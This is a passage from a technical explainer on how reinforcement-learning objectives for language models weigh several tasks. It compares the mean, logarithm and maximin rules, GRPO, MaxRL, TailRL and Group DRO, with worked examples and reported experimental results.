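Changing the unit weights changes the direction of every training step. In the two-parameter example, both tasks improve if crisis support has between 60% and 75% of the weight. The weights also change which finished policy scores highest. B scores higher than A when crisis support has more than a third of the weight, but C scores higher than B only when that share is more than five sixths.

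Developers often set the weights through the data mixture. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, point out that if a fraction vᵢ of the training examples comes from task i, the expected loss is the sum of the task losses weighted by vᵢ. In reinforcement learning, a prompt often contributes nothing when all its rollouts get the same reward, so a task with many such prompts has less influence than its share of the data suggests. Changing the mixture can also have irregular effects. When Cai and colleagues raised the share of mathematics from 10% to 50% and then 90%, mathematics performance improved each time, but chat performance didn't track its own share as consistently.

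Each unit still has a constant slope under fixed weights, so a one-point gain on crisis support adds as much to the objective at a success rate of 95% as at 10%. A developer who wants to give the task less priority as its success rate rises has to keep adjusting the weights or choose a different h.

### Which trade-offs a weighted average can reach

Even with perfectly tuned weights, there may be sensible policies that the mean rule never selects. Suppose a developer has three policies for two tasks:

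| Policy | Coding | Crisis support |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No policy here beats another on both tasks. If coding has weight v, the weighted averages are 0.2 + 0.7v for E, 0.9 − 0.7v for F and 0.5 for G. At every v, either E or F scores at least 0.55, so G never has the highest average. But G scores highest under both the log rule and maximin.

The reason is visible when we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its success rates. With two tasks, all points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, and with more tasks they lie on a flat surface. Maximizing the average means moving that line outward until it touches the last achievable point. The policies that can't improve on one task without losing on another form the Pareto frontier. If the achievable region is convex, meaning it contains the segment between any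 two of its points, every point on the frontier maximizes the average for some choice of weights. If the frontier has a dent, the line stops at the points on either side and never reaches the ones inside, such as G.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that dents are common in two-layer linear neural networks whose hidden layer is shared by all tasks. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, any positive weights let every task reach its best result at once. With only one hidden unit, the achievable region is made up of several curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can lie in the dents where these surfaces meet. They tested this on three prediction tasks from a robotics dataset. The solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered around models that did well on only one or two of the tasks. MGDA, an optimizer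 that computes steps to improve every task at once, reached a balanced solution that none of the weightings had produced.

Choosing between policies at random removes the dents in the frontier. If a server answers each request with policy E with probability t and with F otherwise, its success rate on each task is t times E's rate plus (1 − t) times F's. With t = 0.5, this gives 0.55 on both tasks, which is better than G. Allowing all such mixtures makes the achievable region convex, so every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted average, as Hu and colleagues note.

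The even mixture of E and F maximizes the weighted average only when v = 0.5. At that weight, E alone and F alone also score 0.55, so training can end at any of the three. The developer also has to run two models or train one to imitate both. A language model samples its responses at random, so one network could in principle represent the mixture, but averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their response probabilities.

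### The dispute over multi-task optimizers

Researchers have disagreed about whether this limit matters in practice. Specialized multi-task optimizers such as MGDA recompute how to combine the tasks' gradients at every step. Another, PCGrad, uses a method called gradient surgery. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the two-parameter example, this changes coding's gradient from (3, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) and crisis support's from (−1, 1) to (0, 1). A step along the average of these new gradients raises success on both tasks.

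Giving crisis support about 65% of the weight and leaving the gradients alone produces the same step direction. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, PCGrad amounts to changing the task weights at each step, partly at random if there are more than two tasks. They compared five specialized optimizers with the plain sum of the task losses on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. None consistently beat the sum once it had standard protections against overfitting and unstable training. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the sum on a dataset of faces with 40 attributes to predict. On 50 robot tasks, the sum needed about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and a third optimizer each needed more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these optimizers looked better in earlier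 work partly because they reduce overfitting.

Xin and colleagues tuned the weights as well. For translation from English into French and Chinese, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine data mixtures and six learning rates. The specialized optimizers all fell on the trade-off curve formed by these weighted averages. For French and Romanian, a 30/70 mixture gave the best test results on both languages, while the specialized optimizers stayed near equal weights and did clearly worse. Xin and colleagues suspect that many reported gains came from poorly tuned baselines. Published error rates for weighted averaging on the faces dataset ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, a much wider spread than they found between methods in their own tests.

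Hu and colleagues don't dispute these experiments, but they ask for a theory of why weighted averages do so well in large nonlinear networks, where the achievable region isn't guaranteed to be convex. Spare capacity might be part of the answer, since it removes the trade-offs in their linear networks. But it can't easily explain the translation results, because Xin and colleagues used a small model to make the languages compete.

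Xin and colleagues left the question open for reinforcement learning, and recent results for language models are mixed. Cai and colleagues trained models on mathematics and chat. Their Qwen model averaged 40.4 with an even data mixture, 44.2 with PCGrad and 44.9 with their own module-by-module version of it. A Llama model averaged 25.9, 30.1 and 30.2 with the same three methods. Most of the gain came from PCGrad, the older method. However, about two thirds of the Qwen model's 4.5-point gain came from one of eleven benchmarks, a chat test called AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The baseline was a single even mixture, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient surgery beats well-tuned weights. Ding, Xiong and Yang tested a different specialized optimizer on their four domains, and it averaged 65.3 against 65.6 for plain joint training. With one run of each, that difference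 is too small to mean much.

For now, a developer should probably try several data mixtures before turning to a specialized optimizer. A larger model may be a better use of any leftover computing power. In the translation experiments by Xin and colleagues, a network four times as deep trained slightly faster with a weighted average than the original network did with MGDA, and it improved the trade-off curve for both languages.

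## Averaging the logarithm of success, and the weights built into common algorithms

Some standard algorithms rescale each prompt's rewards in a way that changes the function h, so many developers train with an aggregation rule other than the mean without having chosen one.

### The objectives behind three algorithms

Davis and Recht work out h for several algorithms, assuming rewards of 0 and 1. The simplest is REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. Its average update is ∇p, so h(p) = p, which is the mean rule. RLOO, a common variant that subtracts the average reward of the prompt's other rollouts from each rollout's reward, also follows the mean rule.

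In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses to a prompt, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct responses' log-probabilities and divides by 16, while rejection sampling divides by 4. Since correct responses make up a fraction p of all responses, averaging over them alone gives ∇p/p instead of ∇p, and ∇p/p is the gradient of log p by the chain rule. Rejection sampling therefore nearly follows the log rule, differing only because some prompts yield no correct response. A developer could follow the rule exactly by sampling until they had a fixed number of correct responses, but at a success rate of 0.001 each one takes 1,000 attempts on average.

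This works only if the developer averages within each prompt. If the developer instead pools all the correct responses with equal weight, easy prompts contribute more of them, and the result is the mean rule again.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the most widely used algorithms for training models to reason, subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing ∇p by it gives the weight function w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* independently derives the same h. Both derivations leave out the limits that GRPO usually places on the size of each update.

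Changing the formula to divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective approximately the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying GRPO's updates by the failure rate, 1 − p, gives the weight √((1 − p)/p). *Advantage Shaping* finds this weighting effectively equivalent to the prioritized sampling that Moonshot AI used to train its model Kimi 1.5.

The table shows each rule's weights at five success rates and the policy that rule selects in the four-task example. The last row is for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

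| Rule | h(p) | w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (REINFORCE, RLOO) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Log (nearly: rejection sampling) | log p | 1/p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | B |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 | A |
| GRPO times failure rate | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | √((1 − p)/p) | 9.9 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | B |
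| pass@16 | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ | 16(1 − p)¹⁵ | 13.8 | 3.3 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | C |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the step size.

When the success rate p is below one half, GRPO gives more weight to harder prompts, as its reputation suggests. Above one half, the weight rises again as p approaches 1, so GRPO also rewards perfecting what the model already does well. In the example, it selects A, as the mean rule does, because A's lead on the three easier tasks outweighs its failure at crisis support. If the weight were 1/√p, B would come first.

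These algorithms apply h to single prompts, so the last column assumes that all prompts within a task have the same success rate. Suppose half of the crisis-support prompts have a success rate of 0.19 and the other half 0.01. Applying the log rule to each prompt gives the two halves weights of 5.3 and 100, while applying it to the whole task gives both a weight of 10, because the task's average success rate is 0.10. A developer who thinks of tasks as the units should divide by the task's success rate, which is easier to estimate because it pools the rollouts from many prompts.

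*Advantage Shaping* gives a simple recipe for turning a chosen h into an algorithm. The recipe estimates p from the prompt's rollouts, subtracts the average reward as usual, and multiplies the result by the slope h′ at the estimate. For the log rule, the last step is dividing by the observed success rate.

### The logarithm as a sum over repeated attempts

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. It is a sensible target when a program can check the answers, because the user then needs only one correct attempt. Its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so training for pass@16 almost stops raising the success rate on a prompt once half of the attempts succeed, even though someone who takes the first answer still gets a wrong one half the time.

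*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects pass@k to the log rule through a standard series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients therefore gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + ….

The mean rule keeps only the first term. With T terms, the weight function is

w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(T − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p,

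which equals 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows. Unlike the weight for pass@16, it never falls below 1.

The paper's method, MaxRL, estimates this sum from N rollouts by adding the gradients of the K successful ones and dividing by K, as rejection sampling does. The paper proves that the average of this estimate is exactly the sum of the first N terms. The estimate averages ∇p/p when at least one rollout succeeds and is zero otherwise. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and multiplying this by ∇p/p gives the formula above with T = N.

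Each success counts 1/K instead of 1/N, so its weight is at most N times as large, and reaches that limit only when no other rollout succeeds. In REINFORCE, extra rollouts only reduce noise, but here they also raise the limit and bring the objective closer to the log rule.

The practical version also subtracts the average reward. With 4 successes in 16 rollouts, each success counts +3 and each failure −1. The corresponding values are +0.75 and −0.25 under the mean rule, and about +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. The practical version skips prompts with no successes, which removes one term from the sum, so the highest weight with 16 rollouts is 15.

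### How few rollouts flatten the weights

GRPO's weight has a cap too. Suppose exactly one of M rollouts fails. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(M − 1)/M, so GRPO counts the failure as −√(M − 1), where RLOO counts it as −1. The successes grow by the same factor. When p is close to 1, nearly every group has either one failure or none, and a group with no failures contributes nothing. The weight therefore approaches √(M − 1), which is about 3.9 for 16 rollouts, instead of growing without limit. The same argument with one success gives the same cap near p = 0. The exact formula in Davis and Recht's paper gives the values in between:

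| Weight | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log rule, unlimited rollouts | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Log rule, first 16 terms | 15.9 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, unlimited rollouts | 31.6 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

With 16 rollouts, GRPO's largest weight is only about twice its smallest, so GRPO is much closer to the mean rule than you would expect from its formula. Programmers also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings GRPO even closer to the mean rule.

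The weights alone don't show how hard each prompt pulls on the model, because ∇p also varies with p. Write g₊ for the average gradient of log π over correct responses and g₋ for the average over wrong ones. Then

∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

If g₊ − g₋ has about the same length for every prompt, the pull is proportional to p(1 − p) under the mean rule, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and 1 − p under the log rule. A prompt with a 1% success rate then pulls about one twenty-fifth as hard as a prompt at 50% under the mean rule, a fifth as hard under GRPO and twice as hard under the log rule. In all three cases the pull approaches zero as p approaches 1, even though GRPO's weight rises there.

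### Tests of the log rule

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests MaxRL on image classification. The model assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, so the log-probability of the right label can be computed exactly, and supervised training, which maximizes it, serves as the comparison. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model sampled labels and received a reward of 1 for the right one. The network started from random parameters, with a success rate of about 0.001. In the workshop version of the paper, REINFORCE made almost no progress even with 1,024 rollouts per image, while MaxRL improved as the number of rollouts rose from 16 to 128 to 1,024 and ended close to supervised training.

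The measured gradients fit the formulas for the pull. Under MaxRL they were largest on images with success rates near zero, and under GRPO on images with success rates near one half. But the experiment started from a random network, which developers rarely do in reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this starting point may explain why REINFORCE failed.

The second test used a 3-million-parameter model and a million mazes. After a short period of supervised training, the researchers gave each method between 4 and 128 rollouts per maze. RLOO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. The third test used a 360-million-parameter language model, which went through GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems, 50 times. The table gives final scores in percent for GSM8K and for a separate maze run with smaller batches. PKPO is an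 algorithm that maximizes pass@k directly, here with k = 16.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | not reported | not reported | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL scored higher than RLOO on pass@1, the plain average success rate, even though RLOO maximizes that average. MaxRL also beat PKPO at pass@16, PKPO's own target, by 60.3 to 53.6 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a developer who compared the methods after 10 passes would have preferred the mean rule. The timing suggests that MaxRL did better because it left the model more problems to learn from. By 30 passes, RLOO and GRPO had pushed most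 training problems toward success rates of 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept more in between, and the model learns nothing from a problem at either extreme.

The largest test trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO at pass@1, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, the original 4-billion-parameter model and the GRPO model each solved 23 problems at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27.

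When the researchers took each model's most frequent answer instead, MaxRL led by one problem on that competition, 26.7% to 23.3%. The main comparison at this scale was also with GRPO, so it provides little evidence about how the log rule compares with the mean. Step size may also matter, because the language-model runs used the same learning rate for every method and MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO.

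The same paper tested another member of the power mean family, h(p) = √p, whose weight is proportional to 1/√p. MaxRL did better than this objective on mazes and on GSM8K, where it led by about 20 points at pass@2048, and it did as well or better with the 4-billion-parameter model. These results suggest that an exponent of q = 0 is better than q = 0.5 when successes are rare, but they don't show whether a negative exponent would be better still.

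### Stronger weights and graded rewards

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies this question mathematically, without training any models. The weight function is p^(−γ), where γ equals 1 − q from the power mean formula. The mean rule has γ = 0, the log rule has γ = 1, and larger values favor low success rates even more. For every γ, Zheng derives an estimator that, like MaxRL's, exactly matches a truncated version of the objective for any number of rollouts.

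The estimator multiplies the average gradient of the successful rollouts by a factor that depends on K, the number of successes. Under the mean rule the factor is K/N, so a prompt with one success in 16 gets one sixteenth of the full update. Under the log rule the factor is always 1. With γ = 2 it is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which is 8.5 for one success in 16 and 1 when all succeed. The update would then be largest when it is based on a single successful response, and its variance grows with the square of the factor. This is a good reason not to weight rare successes much more heavily than the log rule does when there are few rollouts.

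Zheng also asks which γ improves a given performance measure fastest if every update has the same length. The answer depends on the measure, how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and the noise, so the log rule has no general advantage. If prompts don't interfere and noise is negligible, Zheng's formula implies that the best weights for a single step are proportional to the measure's slope with respect to each prompt's success rate. For the plain average, that means equal weights. MaxRL's higher pass@1 must therefore come from effects that build up over many steps, such as keeping hard problems solvable. This fits its slow start on GSM8K.

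Many tasks have graded rewards, such as how much faster a rewritten program runs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the log rule to these tasks by turning each graded reward into many pass-or-fail tests. For rewards between 0 and 1, a response passes the test at threshold t if its reward exceeds t. The probability of passing, averaged over all thresholds, equals the mean reward. The paper's method, TailRL, instead maximizes the average logarithm of these probabilities. When rewards are only 0 or 1, all the tests are the same and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

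The rollouts that pass each test share one unit of credit equally. Suppose three rollouts have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three pass the tests up to 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3 = 0.067. The top two split the credit from 0.2 to 0.5, so each gets another 0.15, and the best gets all 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.9. Their totals are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617. The best rollout gets 69% of the credit, compared with 56% if credit were proportional to reward.

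TailRL helped most where good outcomes were possible but rare. In mazes, it could learn even when the starting model found a shortest path as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts, while RLOO and GRPO did not improve reliably. When the starting model succeeded more often, the three methods did about equally well. On a task that required clicking the right element of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO succeeded about equally often on a single attempt. But TailRL matched RLOO's 1,024-attempt success rate with only 8 attempts for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

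The starkest result came from training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up C++ programs. A wrong program earned 0 and a correct one earned its speedup, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the responses were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with RLOO and GRPO learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, with an average reward just under 1. The model trained with TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, but its individual programs were wrong more often. This is acceptable if a test suite filters out the wrong programs, but it could be harmful if a user runs the first one.

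TailRL gives extra weight to reaching good outcomes that the model seldom reaches, but not to avoiding bad ones. If a response very rarely earns close to zero, the probability of passing the lowest tests is almost 1, so the weight on those tests is close to what the mean rule gives them.

### What the log rule neglects

Giving hard prompts priority can lower the average success rate. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens with pass@k. The gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point in the same direction for a single prompt, but the two objectives can conflict across many prompts. The paper gives each prompt an agreement score, the dot product of its own gradient with the gradient of the average success rate. A small step along the pass@k gradient lowers the average exactly when the mean of w(p) times the agreement score is negative.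 For that to happen, the prompts with large weights have to be the ones whose improvement hurts the others.

The same calculation works for the log rule in the earlier two-parameter example, where the gradient was (3, 0) for coding and (−1, 1) for crisis support. At policy A's success rates of 0.95 for coding and 0.10 for crisis support, the log rule gives them weights of 1.05 and 10. With equal unit weights, a step of size η raises crisis-support success by 8.4η and lowers coding success by 10.3η, so average success falls by 0.9η.

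Whether this happens in practice depends on the prompts. Barakat and colleagues cite earlier code-writing experiments in which training for pass@k raised it but lowered pass@1. In the MaxRL experiments, pass@1 ended higher. Most of those experiments trained on one kind of problem, so improving on hard prompts may have helped with the other prompts. A mixture of coding and crisis support might behave differently.

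A second risk is that some of the prompts with the lowest success rates aren't worth training on, for example because their answer keys are wrong. Suppose 2% of prompts have wrong answer keys, the model gives the listed wrong answer to these 1% of the time, and it succeeds on half of its attempts at the other prompts. If the difference g₊ − g₋ has the same length everywhere, the faulty prompts account for 0.08% of the total pull under the mean rule and 3.9% under the log rule. Once success on the other prompts reaches 95%, their pull has shrunk, and the faulty prompts' shares rise to 0.4% and 29%. Late in training, much of the pull under the log rule would therefore teach the model wrong answers. Capping the log rule at its first 16 terms reduces the 29% share to about 6%.

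Correctly labeled prompts that are nearly impossible for the model cause a similar problem. When the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the success may be a lucky guess after faulty reasoning, and the log rule reinforces it more strongly than the mean rule would. Checking the hardest prompts by hand is therefore more valuable under the log rule.

Prompts with no sampled success contribute nothing, even though the log rule gives the most weight to prompts with low success rates, since log p falls toward minus infinity as p approaches zero. At a success rate of 0.001, 16 rollouts include a success only 1.6% of the time. In the GSM8K test, the model drew 128 rollouts per problem on each of 50 passes, and even those 6,400 rollouts would include a success on a one-in-a-million problem less than 1% of the time. No choice of h can fix this, so the developer needs easier versions of the task, worked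 examples or a better starting model.

When success rates are close to 1, the log rule is almost the same as the mean. Its weight is 1.01 at a success rate of 0.99 and 1.0001 at 0.9999, so it gives almost no extra priority to removing a model's last few failures. This matters if those failures are harmful.

### Whether the logarithm has a special status

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents the log rule as the principled objective and the mean rule as a first approximation to it. The argument starts from classification, where supervised training usually chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This means maximizing the sum of the labels' log-probabilities. If we treat "the answer is correct" as the observation for each prompt, its probability is p, and the same principle leads to the log rule. On this view, developers use the mean only because the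 model samples its reasoning before it answers, which makes the gradient of log p hard to compute.

Davis and Recht accept the algebra but doubt the interpretation. When a prompt has many correct answers, p is the sum of their probabilities, and there are no data on how the model should divide probability among them. They think log p is then closer to the objective for a classification problem where any of several labels is correct. They know of no rigorous justification for using the logarithm in this setting and expect the best h to depend on the context.

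The MaxRL paper can partly answer this objection, because it defines the observation as correctness rather than a particular answer. But training prompts with right and wrong answers also lack the frequencies that a classifier learns to match. If 70 of 100 similar blurry photographs show dogs, maximum likelihood teaches a classifier to predict a dog with probability 0.7, which is an advantage over other objectives. With right and wrong answers, the ideal success rate is 1 on every prompt under any increasing h, so the rules differ only about which failures to accept when the model falls short. On that question, the likelihood argument implies maximizing the probability of getting every prompt right in a single run through the list, which few users need.

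The remaining argument for the log rule is experimental, and it is strongest when successes are rare at first, answer keys are reliable and training is long. Under those conditions, even a developer who cares only about the plain average may do better by training with the log rule, and can check by training once with each rule and comparing the final plain averages.

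## Maximizing the worst task's success

Under maximin, no gain on other tasks can make up for a loss on the worst task, whereas the log rule allows this if the gain is large enough. A developer might want maximin if the model has to be usable for every task, or if nobody knows which tasks people will bring to it. If users could bring any mix of tasks, the lowest possible average success is the success rate on the worst task.

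### A game over the task weights

Maximin is equivalent to a game between a developer and an adversary. The developer picks a policy to maximize the weighted average v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ. The adversary then sees the policy and picks the weights to minimize that average. Moving weight from a higher success rate to a lower one always lowers the average, so the adversary puts all the weight on the worst task. Against policy A, the worst task is crisis support, so the average is 0.10.

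Suppose instead that the adversary announces the weights first, and the developer then picks the best policy for them. The adversary will choose the weights that make the best policy's average as low as possible, called the least favorable weights. In the four-task example, these again put all the weight on crisis support, where C scores highest at 0.45. Maximin therefore selects the policy that the mean rule would select with these weights.

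If the achievable region is convex, the maximin policy also maximizes the weighted average success rate under the least favorable weights. Convexity ensures that choosing the policy to maximize this average and the weights to minimize it gives the same value, m, whichever is chosen first. Under the least favorable weights, then, no policy averages more than m. The maximin policy succeeds at a rate of at least m on every task, so it averages at least m under any weights, including these.

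Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prove the corresponding result for convex losses and show that it can fail when the loss is not convex. In their counterexample, the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Similarly, policy G had a higher minimum than E or F, but no weights selected it. The even mixture of E and F does better than G on both tasks, and the least favorable weights for it are one half each.

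Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the game, so maximin algorithms adjust the weights and the policy together.

### The Group DRO algorithm

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means training for the worst weighting of the data within an allowed set. In Group DRO, the developer divides the data into named groups and allows every weighting of them. Sagawa and colleagues gave an algorithm for this that later work on language models has adapted. In a simplified version, the groups start with equal weights, and each step does the following:

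1. Measure each group's current loss.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss.

For policy A, with 1 − p as the loss and a step size of 1, the multipliers add up to 5.78. Dividing each multiplier by this total gives the new weights.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Crisis support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
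| Old weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Multiplier | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 2.46 |
| New weight | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

At the new weights, B's weighted average is 0.60 and A's is 0.56. If the developer could switch immediately to whichever of the three policies had the highest weighted average, they would move to B after this update and to C after the seventh. In real training, the policy changes gradually while the weights change.

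An earlier algorithm put all its weight on the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their version shifts weight between groups gradually. For convex losses, they prove that it approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee applies to the average of the models from every step, and it doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The extra bookkeeping added less than 5% to the running time.

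### Memorizing small groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on classifiers. One dataset had 4,795 training photographs of birds, mostly waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The smallest group, waterbirds in front of land, had 56. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on new photographs overall but 60.0% on the worst group. On celebrity portraits, where the task was to identify hair color, it reached 94.8% overall and 41.1% on the worst group.

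On the portraits, Group DRO at first didn't improve the worst group's test accuracy, which stayed at 41.1%. The network had memorized the training data, so its training accuracy was close to 100% in every group. The adversary gives more weight to groups with higher training loss, but every group's loss was already close to zero.

The remedy was regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, the network had to make some errors, and the objective determined which examples it got wrong. On the portraits, Group DRO now got 86.7% of the worst group right, against 37.8% for ordinary training, though its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 95.8%. On a third dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the penalty didn't help but stopping training early did. Group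 DRO then got 77.7% of the worst group right, against 66.0% for ordinary training.

Small groups still tended to do worse on new data than in training. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a constant divided by √n to the loss of each group with n training examples. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this came within 3.4 points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the birds and 5.6 points on the portraits. But group size is a poor guide to which group needs more emphasis. On the sentence task, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training, because it overemphasized a rare group that was already easy to fit.

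A developer who trains many times on the same few hundred crisis-support prompts could run into the same problem. Success on those prompts would rise, and the adversary would shift weight to other tasks even though new users still got bad responses. Setting the weights by success on held-out prompts would avoid this.

### Adapting the game to GRPO

*Multi-Task GRPO* applies the worst-group game to reasoning tasks and finds that the loss can no longer identify the worst task. The differences that GRPO computes between rollouts of the same prompt are all zero whether every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, so a task the model always fails looks the same as one it has mastered. The method therefore sets the weights by average reward instead.

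This leads to a second problem. When the weights depended only on reward, nearly all the weight went to the current worst task and stayed there until another task became the worst. One of the three tasks, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, received almost no weight after the early steps.

To prevent this collapse, the method gives each task a score of I + λJ, where J is its average reward and I is how much the latest update improved its GRPO objective. Tasks with low scores gain weight. Suppose one task has an average reward of 0.4 and just improved by 0.1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and has stopped improving. With λ = 0.2, they score 0.18 and 0.10, so weight moves to the stalled task. With λ = 2, they score 0.90 and 1.00, so weight moves to the task with the lower reward. A large λ is close to maximin, while a small one favors similar improvement across tasks. The reward term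 is always necessary because a mastered task also stops improving and would otherwise gain weight.

A task can also get less training than its weight calls for if many of its prompts contribute nothing. In one run, the weights assigned about 80% of training to ARC, a task about inferring a rule from examples, but ARC made up only about 45% of the useful prompts. The paper's ratio-preserving sampler discards prompts that contribute nothing and draws new ones until each task has its intended share or the sampler reaches a retry limit. If it usually discards 60% of a task's prompts, it starts by drawing 2.5 times as many as it needs.

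The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, ARC and Zebra logic puzzles. DAPO, in the table below, is a variant of GRPO that also discards uninformative prompts but doesn't preserve each task's share.

| Method | Worst task (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

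With λ = 0.25, adaptive weights and the sampler together raised accuracy on the worst task to 58.8%. The sampler alone, which gives each task an equal share of useful prompts, reached 54.6%, so most of the improvement over GRPO didn't require a worst-case objective. Adaptive weights added about 4 points, but without the sampler they lowered average accuracy by 8 points.

Each step took about 10% longer than with DAPO, but the worst task improved faster. With λ = 0.2, it reached 50% after 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO.

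When each task had easy, medium and hard versions (nine tasks in all), raising λ had a clearer drawback, because average accuracy fell. At λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task reached 46.3%, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Small values of λ helped the hard tasks but hurt the easy ones. Training on the three kinds of task one after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model partly forgot the earlier ones.

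A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics showed the largest gain over DAPO. It scored 37.6% on its worst task with λ = 0.2, compared with 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO.

*Multi-Task GRPO* also tested a regularizer that pulls the weights toward equality. With three tasks, this matched the improvement-based weights on the worst task and had a higher average. With nine tasks, the same regularization strength did worse than DAPO on the worst task. A program could check the answers in all of these tasks, so it is unclear how well the method works with a reward model, whose scores may not be comparable between tasks.

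### Groups formed by difficulty

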